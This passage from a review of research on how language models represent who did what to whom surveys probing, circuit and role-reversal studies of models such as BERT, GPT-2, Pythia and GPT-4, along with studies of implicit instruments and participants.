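Removing these neurons hurt the two smallest of the researchers' own models and helped the two largest. The researchers suggest that the agent neurons in larger models interfere with processing elsewhere. The gain of 14.4 points comes from a single run. The researchers also tuned that model on the questions after removing the neurons, so it might have learned the task better the second time.

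The tests on GPT-2 and Pythia are more reliable. The researchers ran each test five times without tuning the models after removing neurons, and removing random neurons had almost no effect. In both families, the damage from removing agent neurons shrinks to about zero as the models get larger. The largest Pythia model's gain is well within the margin of error, so the results are good evidence that agent neurons become less necessary, but not that they become harmful. A larger model may have several other units that can do the same job.

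Griffiths and Musolesi also conclude that larger models spread role processing more widely. When they switched off whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time, about 2.3 of the 4 layers in their smallest model (58%) accounted for 80% of the effect on agents, compared with 21.3 of 48 (44%) in the larger GPT-2. The effect was spread over more layers in the larger model, but it was slightly more concentrated relative to the model's size.

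### Circuits for roles that a preposition signals

Instead of starting with probes, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, started with a model's predictions and worked backwards to the components that produced them. They used pairs of unfinished sentences:

- "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with a goal, such as *office*.
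- "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with an instrument, such as *truck*.

The researchers treated each model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, joined by connections called edges. An edge from component u to component v represents the part of v's input that comes from u. To find out whether an edge matters, they could replace u's contribution with the one it makes for the other sentence, and see how much worse the prediction becomes. Doing this separately for every edge would take too long, so they estimated the effect with the formula

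score(u → v) = Δᵤ · ḡᵥ

Here Δᵤ is the difference between u's outputs for the two sentences. The gradient ḡᵥ measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each number of v's input, averaged over five points between the two sentences. The score is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If Δᵤ were (2, −1) and ḡᵥ were (0.3, 0.1), the score would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the replacement would raise the loss by about 0.5.

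For each role, Aljaafari and colleagues kept the 200 edges with the largest scores and called the result a circuit. In Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter next-token model, the 20 most important components accounted for 89–92% of the total score in the circuits for four main roles.

That concentration is less extreme than it sounds, because each of these circuits had only 31 to 36 components. If the importance had been spread evenly, 20 components would have accounted for 56–65% of it. The circuits are small compared with the whole model, which has about 144 heads and feed-forward layers, but the researchers kept only 200 edges, which limits how large a circuit can be.

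The choice of sentences affects what we can conclude from the circuits. The sentences in each pair differ only in the preposition, which comes just before the word to be predicted. A model could predict that word without a general idea of a goal or an instrument if it learned that places often follow "delivered the package to the" and vehicles or tools often follow "with the", just as Elman and McRae's network linked restaurants with knives. However, the circuits for location and instrument worked about as well when the researchers reworded the phrase that introduced the role, so those circuits don't depend on one exact wording.

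The researchers also kept only the pairs that a model completed correctly both times. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it can't show how often the model succeeds. The study covers eight roles (beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic), but not agent or patient. The courier is the agent in both example sentences, so comparing them doesn't show how the model identifies the agent.

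### When the circuits appear during training

Pythia's developers released copies of the models from many points in training, which let Aljaafari and colleagues track the circuits over 143,000 steps. They recorded when removing a circuit first consistently harmed performance, and when its most important components stopped changing much:

| Role in Pythia-1B | Removal first harms performance | Main components settle |
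|---|---|---|
| Goal | Step 0 | Step 1,000 |
| Instrument | Step 32 | Step 128 |
| Location | Step 128 | Step 128 |
| Time | Step 512 | Step 5,000 |
| Beneficiary | Never consistently | Step 50,000 |

The researchers found no sharp change in how concentrated the circuits were, so they conclude that the circuits develop gradually. The circuits' usefulness varied much more, and for beneficiaries it rose sharply around step 50,000 and then fell.

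The earliest dates are hard to accept as evidence of learning. Training has not begun at step 0, so the goal circuit can't reflect anything learned from text. If an untrained network can pass the test, a pass at step 32 is also weak evidence of learning.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a study of grammar, gives a more plausible timeline for the same models. It tested whether Pythia models continue "The keys to the cabinet" with *are* and "The key to the cabinet" with *is*. At training step 512, the models still preferred singular verbs for both. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B got 99% of the pairs right.

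The circuit kept changing long after that. In Pythia-1B, two attention heads controlled the choice of verb early in training, but a different head controlled it by the end. The circuit also shrank, until 18 neurons and a single head could account for most of the model's performance on the task. This supports Aljaafari and colleagues' broader finding that a circuit can keep changing for most of training, although matching a verb to its subject is a different task from working out who acted on whom. Researchers who find a circuit in a half-trained model therefore can't assume that the finished model works the same way.

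### How the three findings can all be true

The three studies looked for different roles in different kinds of sentences and in different parts of the models, but a single model could produce all their results. When it reads "The nurse was treated by the doctor", its attention heads could bring information about the passive verb to the word *doctor*. The hidden state for *doctor* would then encode that the doctor did the treating. By the full stop, the model would have stored the grammatical subject, the other noun, and the fact that the sentence was passive.

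Those three facts are enough to identify the agent, which is the subject if the sentence is active and the other noun if it is passive. A linear classifier can't apply a rule that reverses in this way, so Denning and colleagues' classifiers would do badly at the full stop even though all three facts were still there.

Griffiths and Musolesi's answer layer would do better on the same model because it reads the hidden state of every word, including the nouns, and because natural sentences provide extra clues. Aljaafari and colleagues would find compact circuits for goals and instruments because a preposition just before the prediction limits what can follow. Those circuits could be separate from whatever identifies the doctor as the agent.

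This is only one possible explanation, but it can be tested. If it is right, the full stop should carry information about subjects and objects, and each noun should carry information about its own role.

### What larger models store at the full stop

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues extended the tensor-product analysis to seven large transformer language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For a sentence like "The spy helped the poet", they fitted one vector to each word and one to each grammatical role. They then tried to reconstruct the model's hidden state at the full stop by multiplying each word's vector by its role's vector and adding the products.

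The reconstructions were close in all seven models. The researchers also used them to edit the hidden states of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. After the model had read "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved *clever* from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The method also worked for new combinations. After fitting the vectors to sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, the researchers could reconstruct the hidden states for sentences in which it was. This is the kind of evidence that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires, because it suggests that the model represents *scientist* as a subject using parts it also uses for *scientist* in other roles and for other subjects.

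Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B on sentences like "The actor will see the chef". Linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the hidden state at the full stop. Reconstructions from word and role vectors explained more than 60% of the variation in these models' hidden states, compared with more than 90% in models designed to summarise sentences.

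Both studies support the idea that the full stop carries grammatical roles, which fits the explanation above. They provide less evidence about agents and patients. All of Zhang and McCoy's sentences were active, so the subject was always the one doing the seeing. McCoy and colleagues included some passives, but their labels were still subject and object. GPT-OSS had further training after next-token prediction, so the editing result doesn't show what prediction alone can teach.

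### Agents and patients in larger models

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested agents and patients directly in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They describe Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B as base models, and the third was instruction-tuned. Each of the 2,400 sentences was about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Each person appeared equally often as agent and patient, and equally often first and second. Sentence structures varied and included passives, so always choosing the first noun would be right only half the time.

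When the researchers trained and tested a linear probe on the same pairs of people, it identified the roles from the final token with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989. This is far higher than Denning and colleagues' classifiers achieved, but the task was easier because the probe only had to give the role of one person in one sentence and had seen every type of structure during training. The probe could also use all 5,120 numbers in each Qwen3.6-27B hidden state, which is more than twice the number of sentences. When the researchers reduced the hidden states to 16 random combinations of their numbers, accuracy fell to between 0.59 and 0.64.

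The probes did much worse on people they hadn't seen in training. At the final token, accuracy fell to 0.283, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the way the test works, and the task does seem poorly defined at that point in the sentence. A probe can learn to identify the doctor, rather than the nurse, as the agent. But that training gives it no basis for matching either person to the doctor in a new sentence about a driver and a passenger.

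The test makes more sense at the noun, where the probe only has to classify that person as the agent or the patient. Accuracy there was between 0.594 and 0.644 for new pairs, which is better than chance, but random combinations of the numbers did about as well, at 0.575 to 0.713. The models clearly distinguish a doctor who treats someone from a doctor who receives treatment, but there is much weaker evidence that a linear probe can find one general sign of being an agent, shared by doctors and drivers.

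A model could have a perfectly general code for agents and still fail this test. In the tensor-product example, the agent role was (1, 1) and the patient role was (1, −1). Multiplying these by the tiger's vector, (2, 1), gives (2, 2, 1, 1) for the tiger as agent and (2, −2, 1, −1) for the tiger as patient. A probe could learn to add the second and fourth numbers and answer "agent" if the total is positive. The same rule works for the panther, but it fails for a new animal, such as a goat with the vector (−3, 1):

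| Animal | Total as agent | Total as patient | Is the probe right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (2, 1) | 3 | −3 | Yes |
| Panther (1, 3) | 4 | −4 | Yes |
| Goat (−3, 1) | −2 | 2 | No, both times |

The network uses the same agent and patient vectors for all three animals, yet the probe always reverses the goat's role. A researcher who knew the goat's own vector could still recover its role without error. McCoy and colleagues' method has this advantage because it learns a vector for *scientist* from sentences in which the word plays other roles. Dawlah and colleagues' probes had not been trained on the new people in any role. The two results are therefore compatible. A fairer test of a general agent code would train the probe on each person as a patient, then test it on the same person as an agent.

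## Whether predictions change when the roles are swapped

A model that tracks who did what to whom should make different predictions when the participants swap roles. The role-reversal test checks this using only the model's output. Researchers keep the words of a sentence but swap who acts on whom, then compare the probability the model gives to the verb or the whole sentence in each version. A model that ignored word order would give both versions the same probability.

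### The waitress and the customer

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, ran this test on BERT with sentences from an experiment on human readers. In one pair, BERT had to fill in the last word of a sentence about what a restaurant owner forgot:

- … which customer the waitress had ___.
- … which waitress the customer had ___.

*Served* fits the top sentence much better, because waitresses serve customers. BERT learned by predicting masked words, but only a full stop follows the blank here, so it had little more context than a next-token model would have.

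Researchers often measure the effect of a swap with surprisal, the negative log probability of a word:

S(word | context) = −log₂ p(word | context)

The effect is the surprisal of *served* in the swapped sentence minus its surprisal in the original. It is positive if the model assigns the verb a higher probability in the original, where it fits. In the larger version of BERT, the probability of *served* was 0.6 higher in the original sentence. Suppose the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, which are made-up values with that gap. The surprisals would be 0.32 and 2.32 bits, so the effect would be 2 bits, and *served* would be four times as likely in the original. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.05 have the same gap, but *served* would be 13 times as likely in the original, and the effect would be 3.7 bits.

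BERT's prediction therefore depended heavily on the roles. Even so, *served* was still its top choice after the swap, and its other top choices included nothing that a customer would typically do to a waitress, such as *tipped*. The results for all 88 sentences were similarly mixed:

| | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Verb more probable where it fits | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| More probable by at least 0.01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |
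| People's favourite verb in the model's top five | 27.3% | 37.5% |

When people completed the same sentences, the share who chose the verb differed by 0.233 on average between the two versions. Ettinger concluded that BERT was much less sensitive to roles than people. The 0.01 threshold somewhat exaggerates this gap, because a verb whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 becomes ten times as likely, yet the increase of 0.009 is below the threshold.

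Ettinger also replaced *customer* or *waitress* with a vague word like *one* or *other*. The larger model's top-five accuracy fell from 37.5% to about 20% when either noun was replaced, while the smaller model's accuracy barely changed. The larger model was using the two nouns together, and the smaller one mostly relied on whichever was available.

### Human experiments repeated on models

People's first reactions to swapped roles are also weak. The N400, the brain response that signals a poor fit, is about the same for *served* in both sentences. People distinguish the two sentences only when they have more time. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) tested whether seven models show the same pattern as people across three kinds of change. The models were three sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and its relative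 RoBERTa.

| Change | Pairs | Verb fits | Verb doesn't fit | People's first response | Effect on models' surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the participants | 120 | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | Little difference | Smallest |
| Change the verb form | 96 | the hearty meal was devoured | the hearty meal was devouring | Little difference | Largest |
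| Replace a participant | 120 | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | Clear difference | In between |

The models generally gave verbs a higher probability in contexts where they fit, although swapping the participants had no effect on GPT-2 Small. No model matched people, whose first response is weak for both changes that involve roles. Lee and colleagues infer that people handle the two changes with one general process, while the models rely more on particular words.

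The verb-form experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. It compares two words, *devoured* and *devouring*, which may differ in how common they are as well as in how well they fit. Probes on the verbs' hidden states scored almost perfectly in every model tested, but they only had to distinguish *-ed* from *-ing*.

The task was harder for the probes on the swapped pairs, where the verb stays the same. They did little better than chance in GPT-2 Small, but reached about 70% in GPT-2 Medium and the larger BERT, and 80–90% in the larger RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score fell from 90% to 70% in its final layers, so some of the information may be lost before the model makes its prediction.

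Lee and colleagues also looked for an attention head that connects the verb to its subject. In GPT-2 Small, they found one that gave 0.53 of its attention to the subject and less than 0.2 to the object, whether or not the roles were swapped. They suggest that the model identifies the roles correctly but fails to use them when predicting the verb. However, they picked this head because it attended to the subject in these sentences, where the subject comes just before the verb. A head that attended to nearby words would give much the same result.

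### Impossible and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities of whole sentences. In half of its main test pairs, swapping the roles makes the event impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". In the other half, it only makes the event unlikely, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny". A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher score.

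| | Possible or impossible (128 pairs) | Likely or unlikely (129 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MPT, 30 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 |

When one event in a pair is impossible, a model can usually identify the possible one from animacy (whether each participant is alive) alone. It can learn that people come before *bought* and objects come before *was bought* without representing who did what to whom. That rule doesn't help with the nanny and the boy, because either can tutor or be tutored. The model has to combine who is tutoring whom with what it has learned about nannies and boys, so only pairs like this one give a reasonable test of roles.

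They still don't isolate roles completely. One of the simpler systems in the study is given each noun's grammatical function and rates how typical the noun is as the verb's subject or object. It scored 0.90 on the impossible events but about 0.49, no better than guessing, on the unlikely ones. A system can therefore fail on the nanny and the boy even when its input identifies the subject noun, because it has too little information about tutoring.

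For fully reversible sentences, neither version should score higher than the other. Kauf and colleagues included pairs such as "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback" and its reverse, and the models gave both versions similar scores. To find out whether a model represents who kissed whom, a researcher would have to examine its predictions about what happens next, or look inside the model as Denning and colleagues did.

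Animacy doesn't fully explain why the models do better on impossible events than on unlikely ones. In another set of pairs, the agent was a person and the patient was a thing in both versions, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The models averaged 0.89 on these pairs, while people scored 0.99. The models averaged 0.96 for the impossible events and 0.78 for the nanny type. One possible reason for the gap is that writers tend to report unusual events and leave out ordinary ones, so text makes unlikely events look more common than they are, while impossible events hardly appear in it. Larger models did steadily better on the unlikely events, but even the 30-billion-parameter model stayed well below people.

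Kauf and colleagues also found that the models' scores for active and passive versions of the same sentence were closely correlated (0.79 to 0.93), and took this as evidence that the models generalise across grammar. But the two versions share their nouns and verb, and rare words lower a sentence's score whatever its grammar. Even sentences with opposite roles had correlated scores (0.57 to 0.95). The models' similar performance on active and passive pairs is better evidence. When the researchers replaced the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", the correlations between the original and reworded sentences' scores were only 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people.

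### Rating how well a noun fits a role

A model can fail a swap because it lacks knowledge of events, so it helps to test that knowledge separately. One way is to name the role and ask the model how well a noun fits it. For example, *pizza* should get a low rating as the agent of *eat* and a high one as its patient. In *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation*, Alshemali, Bauer and Marton (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo and CodeLlama for such ratings and measured their correlation with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked all the items in the same order.

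| Roles rated | Best earlier system | GPT-4-turbo, asked directly | GPT-4-turbo, reasoning in steps | CodeLlama, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Instrument | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Mostly agent and patient (414 items) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Agent and patient (about 1,440 items) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

GPT-4-turbo's results for locations and instruments are impressive, given that the best earlier systems had learned from text with role labels. It did worse on agents and patients, perhaps partly because the prompts used PropBank's codes for these roles, such as "Arg0" and "Arg1", but ordinary words for locations and instruments. Adding the word "PropBank" to the step-by-step prompts raised the correlations slightly. Having the model first write sentences with the noun in the role raised the correlation on the 414 items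 from 0.28 to 0.54.

GPT-4-turbo also made mistakes about events. It rated a razor as a very good instrument for cutting, but people rarely describe shaving as cutting and don't use razors on fruit. Alshemali and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen the human ratings in training. Both models had also been tuned further, so we can't tell from the ratings what they learned from prediction training alone.

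### Newer base models

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen. They replaced words instead of swapping roles, and deliberately set animacy against the association between words. One comparison was between these sentences:

- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

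Some pairs compare an unlikely event with an impossible one, such as an explorer or a brake giving out parking tickets. On these pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. The near-perfect scores on laptops and teachers can depend on the alternative being an ordinary event, so they don't show that models reliably rule out impossible agents.

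Some of the Mandarin sentences come closer to a role reversal. The models had to prefer "The student solved the math problem" to either "The student baffled the math problem" or "The student restrained the math problem". They were wrong more often with *baffled*, a verb that would make sense if the math problem were the agent. A model would make this kind of mistake if it matched the verb to the two nouns without giving enough weight to their roles. But *baffled* is more closely related to math problems than *restrained* is, so word association alone could explain the result.

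A model's hidden states may distinguish plausible from implausible events better than its probabilities do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that language models' representations reflect people's judgments of how plausible events are. Probabilities still work on easier comparisons. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) confirmed that the models it used could tell plausible words from implausible ones by surprisal.

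### Models tuned to answer questions

Current tuned models can answer questions about swapped sentences very accurately. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences with clauses like "The cocktail blended the bartender", then asked questions like "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were right nearly 100% of the time.

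Animacy makes this test harder, although it made the laptop and teacher pairs easier. A model that treated the living participant as the agent would wrongly predict that the bartender did the blending. To answer correctly, the model has to rely on the grammar even though the event described is absurd.

The researchers selected the models and sentence types partly for high accuracy, so the scores don't cover every construction. They left out sentences with two objects, such as "Doris gave Cary the book", because accuracy on them was too low. The same filter removed these sentences from the results for people.

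In a harder version, the models had to solve sums whose numbers were scattered between the words of the sentence. GPT-4o then made more mistakes on the absurd sentences, especially passives and sentences about giving or buying things for someone. It seems to have relied on what usually happens. People showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.75 on absurd sentences and from 0.95 to 0.82 on sensible ones, although only 14 people's results were usable.

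These results show that the best tuned models can use grammar to identify the agent even when world knowledge points to the other participant. Earlier results from BERT and GPT-2 had suggested that language models were only weakly sensitive to swapped roles. However, prediction training alone may not have produced this ability. The models might have learned the grammar through prediction and how to answer questions about it through tuning, or tuning might also have improved how they assign roles.

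Comparing base and tuned versions of the same model can help separate these explanations. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, did this for three models with 7 billion parameters, using the pairs like the nanny and the boy. These are the shares of pairs in which the likelier event got the higher probability:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
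|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Falcon | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| MPT | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Tuning didn't improve any model's probabilities, and it made Mistral's significantly worse. But when the researchers asked the tuned Mistral which of two sentences was more plausible, its accuracy was 0.84, about the same as when they used the base model's probabilities. The base model scored only 0.63 when asked the same question. Tuning may therefore have mainly made Mistral's existing knowledge easier to elicit with questions. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance on any of the questions, even after tuning.

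Those models are much smaller and older than the best current systems, and Kauf and colleagues note that developers increasingly restrict access to the probabilities of newer ones. Researchers with access to both versions of a current model could have each continue "The cocktail blended the bartender. The one that got blended was the". If the base model favoured *bartender* here, and *cocktail* when the first sentence was "The bartender blended the cocktail", prediction training would have been enough for it to track the roles.

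## Inferring unmentioned instruments and participants

In a role-reversal test, the text names everyone whose role is in question. A model can also expect a participant that the text leaves out, as Elman and McRae's small network did when it inferred a knife or an axe from where the event took place. A language model can easily expect *knife* after "She sliced the bread", and it could do so for several reasons.

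### Three kinds of missing participant

Some verbs require a participant even when the sentence doesn't mention it. In *What with?*, Koenig and colleagues (2008) surveyed English verbs that require or allow an instrument, and found that both kinds constrain how the event ends. Slicing, for example, has to produce slices, which takes some kind of edge. Eating allows an instrument such as a fork but doesn't require one, since people can eat with their fingers. In *Event Participants and Verbal Semantics*, Rissman, Rawlins and Landau treat the distinction as a matter of degree, with the instrument more salient for *slice* than for *eat*. They collected judgments from speakers of Spanish and Mandarin and argue that these languages, like English, have no sharp boundary between the two kinds of verb.

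The situation can also suggest a participant that no verb requires. "They had dinner at a restaurant" suggests a waiter, but the restaurant could turn out to be self-service. Readers in a study by Metusalem and colleagues seem to have made a similar connection when a story about a medal partly activated the idea of a podium.

Sometimes the text has already mentioned the participant but leaves it out of the sentence about the event. Cheng and Erk (2018), in *Implicit Argument Prediction with Event Knowledge*, give the example of a news report on the number of people infected by Ebola "since the outbreak began", which adds that nearly 1,500 have died. The reader has to infer that Ebola is what broke out and what killed them.

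Omitted participants also differ in how definite they are. "She ate" means she ate something, while "She won" refers to a contest the listener should be able to identify. Chaves, Kay and Michaelis call the first reading existential and the second anaphoric. They argue that neither meaning nor context fully predicts which verbs allow an omission. For instance, English speakers say "She ate" but not "She devoured". To predict the words that follow "She ate", a model should spread its probability over many foods. After "She won", it should use the earlier text to identify the contest.

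### Three explanations for one prediction

Suppose a model reads "She sliced the bread. The tool she used was a" and gives *knife* a high probability. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Word association.** *Knife* often appears near *sliced*, *bread* and *tool*, so these words make it more likely whatever part the knife plays.
- **An expectation tied to the role.** The model has learned what people usually slice things with, and expects those things as the instrument in particular.
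- **An inference about this situation.** The model keeps track of what is available to this woman in this kitchen, and works out what she must have used.

All three predict *knife* here, so a useful test needs texts for which they predict different words:

| Text before "The tool she used was a" | Word association | Role expectation | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sliced the bread. | knife | knife | knife |
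| She sliced the knife in two. | knife | saw | saw |
| The knife was lost, and all she had was a wire. She sliced the cheese. | knife | knife | wire |

When the knife is the thing being sliced, word association favours *knife* as the tool even more strongly than before, because the word has just appeared. A model that represents the knife as the patient should expect a different tool. When the knife is lost, the usual slicing tool is the wrong answer, and the model has to use the facts of the story. The text must leave out "with a wire" when it describes her slicing the cheese, because the model could otherwise copy the answer.

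Even so, a model might choose *wire* only because it appeared more recently than *knife*. A researcher could control for this with a second version in which the wire is lost and all she has is a knife. The effect of losing the knife, instead of the wire, would then be

log₂ [p(wire | knife lost) / p(knife | knife lost)] − log₂ [p(wire | wire lost) / p(knife | wire lost)]

Suppose the model gives *knife* a probability of 0.20 and *wire* 0.10 when the knife is lost, and 0.40 and 0.01 when the wire is lost. The effect is −1 − (−5.3), or 4.3 bits, even though *knife* is more probable in both cases. A model that ignored which tool was lost and had no bias towards recent words would score zero.

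But recency could also produce a positive score, since the available tool comes second in both versions. Reversing the order, as in "All she had was a wire, because the knife was lost", would test for this. A model could still succeed by avoiding any noun linked to *lost*, so another version should have her find the knife again before she slices the cheese.

A model that uses roles to infer an unmentioned instrument might learn separately what people slice with, dig with and stir with, or it might have a general instrument role that covers all three. Rissman and Majid found surprisingly little evidence that even people have a general category of instruments, so it is safer to look for the separate roles.

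### Models that receive parsed or labelled events

Some of the clearest work on missing participants used models trained on text already labelled with roles. Tilk, Demberg and colleagues (2016), in *Event participant modelling with neural networks*, ran a role-labelling program over about 138 million sentences, mostly from British web pages. Their network took the main words of an event, their roles, and the role to be filled, and gave each of 50,000 words a probability of filling it. It could therefore directly predict what someone probably served, or where, even if the text didn't mention it.

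One version of the network processed the words in order, like a language model. The researchers compared its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, with that of a similar network that had no role labels. The labels reduced perplexity from 473 to 238, or by about one bit per verb or participant. This suggests roles are very useful for prediction, but it overstates what a next-token model could gain from learning them, because the labels included the role of the *next* word, which a next-token model has to predict as well.

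The network's probabilities for instruments correlated at 0.45 with people's ratings of how well each tool suited a verb. Its training data had no separate label for instruments, so the researchers used the label for manner, which covers how an action is done. Given an agent and a verb, as in "journalist check", the network ranked the better-fitting object higher 69% of the time, such as *spelling* over *tires*. That test had only 64 sentence pairs, too few for firm conclusions.

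Cheng and Erk studied participants that appear elsewhere in the text. They used programs to extract events from Wikipedia and identify which phrases referred to the same thing, then trained a network to tell an event's real participant from another one in the same passage. In the test, they removed one participant from an event, and the network had to choose it from all the people and things the document mentioned more than once. The short documents had about 12 candidates on average, and the long ones had 37.

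| Method | Short documents | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| Most frequently mentioned candidate | 22.8% | 17.2% |
| Similarity between word vectors | 38.4% | 21.5% |
| Event network | 41.9% | 21.8% |
| Event network, plus each candidate's prominence | 47.8% | 27.9% |

The event network did only slightly better than comparing word vectors, a form of word association, though the vectors had separate entries for a company as subject and as object. Information about each candidate's prominence, mainly how often the text mentioned it, helped more. A language model that correctly fills in a missing participant might therefore just be choosing whatever the passage is mostly about.

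Ordinary text doesn't mark where a participant is missing. Cheng and Erk also tested their network on 966 omitted participants of nouns such as *sale* and *investment*, which Gerber and Chai had labelled by hand. The network had to decide whether anything was missing and which role it filled. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong answers and missed participants, was 14.3 out of 100. Adding a separate classifier for deciding whether a role needed filling, further training on choosing between roles, and information about prominence raised the score to 49.6. Choosing a participant for a known gap is evidently much easier than finding the gap, and a next-token model must do both without labels.

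### Transformers trained on plain text

Pedinotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Cat Drink the Coffee?*, tested whether transformers had learned similar knowledge from plain text. They gave each model a sentence about an event with one participant left blank, then compared the probability it assigned to each candidate with people's ratings of how common the event was. In a sentence about a cook cleaning a fish, for example, the candidates were *knife* and *sponge*. They compared the transformers with SDM, an earlier system that uses a large graph of events extracted from parsed text.

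| Blank | Items | SDM | RoBERTa | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 31 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Location | 115 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Time | 89 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Patient | 323 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

GPT-2 was the only next-token model in the study. It did slightly better than SDM on everything except instruments, but the instrument result is very uncertain. The researchers had to leave out any word that wasn't in every model's vocabulary, which removed 69 of the 100 instrument items. With only 31 left, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

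The instrument items also can't distinguish between the three explanations. In most of them, the unsuitable tool was barely related to the rest of the event, so a model could reject it by word association alone. The knife and the sponge are a better pair, because *sponge* is closely associated with *clean*, even though a sponge is the wrong tool for cleaning a fish.

The items about agents and patients were harder because both candidates suited the verb, and only the other participant showed which was more typical. The smaller BERT model chose *coffee* as something a cat drank, apparently because it is a common object of *drink* and the model gave too little weight to *cat*. Pedinotti and colleagues concluded from this and further tests that transformers often relied on frequent words and familiar phrases. Still, RoBERTa chose the more typical patient in 91% of pairs and GPT-2 in 90%, so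 they must usually have used more than the verb.

Later studies of instruments also used text that calls for a tool. Aljaafari and colleagues' instrument circuit responds to sentences ending in "with the", where the preposition signals that an instrument may follow. Alshemali and colleagues named the role in their prompts when they asked GPT-4-turbo to rate instruments. These studies show that models have learned which tools suit which events, but they can't show whether a model represents a knife when it processes "She sliced the bread" and nothing in the text calls for a tool.

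### Tracing an inference inside a transformer

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, looked inside models for a related kind of inference. They used pairs of sentences in which one word or phrase changes the meaning of a pronoun:

- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful.
- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available.

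The pronoun refers to Paul in the first sentence and George in the second. To see this, a reader has to know already that someone who tries to call may fail and that the person called may be busy, since the sentences don't explain either point.

The researchers replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities of the two names. Of the models whose internals they could study, the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best. It gave the right name a higher probability in both sentences for only 31.5% of the 200 pairs, although the probabilities shifted in the right direction for 81.5%. People got both right 94.1% of the time. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers tested with questions, scored 51.0%, or 67.3% when it reasoned step by step.

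To trace the inference, Yamakoshi and colleagues took the hidden state of one token at one layer and replaced it with the state from the other sentence. They then measured how much this changed the odds between the names. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that ALBERT originally gives *Paul* 0.6 and *George* 0.2, so the odds are 3 to 1. If a replacement changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the odds become 1 to 2, and the effect is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6. An effect of 1 would mean the replacement didn't change the odds.

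In the early layers, replacing the state of *successful* with that of *available* switched the model's answer. In the middle layers, states elsewhere in the sentence began to matter, including the comma's state in one example. The states of the two names mattered only in the last few layers. The information therefore seems to spread from the final word to the rest of the sentence and then to the names, from which it can reach the blank. Twenty-three of the model's 64 attention heads significantly affected this process.

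Two controls make this more convincing. Swapping states between sentences that ended in synonyms, such as *available* and *accessible*, had no significant effect. When grammar alone determined the answer, as in "They tried to call George but ___ wasn't", the information passed more directly from the verb to the blank.

Yamakoshi and colleagues do not claim to have found a full model of the situation. A language model could choose *pie* over *boat* before "was tasty" without understanding the rest of the sentence. To check for such shortcuts, they tried to pick each answer from the similarity between the words' initial embeddings. This solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right. The check rules out the simplest word associations, but not a learned pattern that links the subject of *tried* with *successful*, which would be closer to a role expectation than to an inference about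 Paul.

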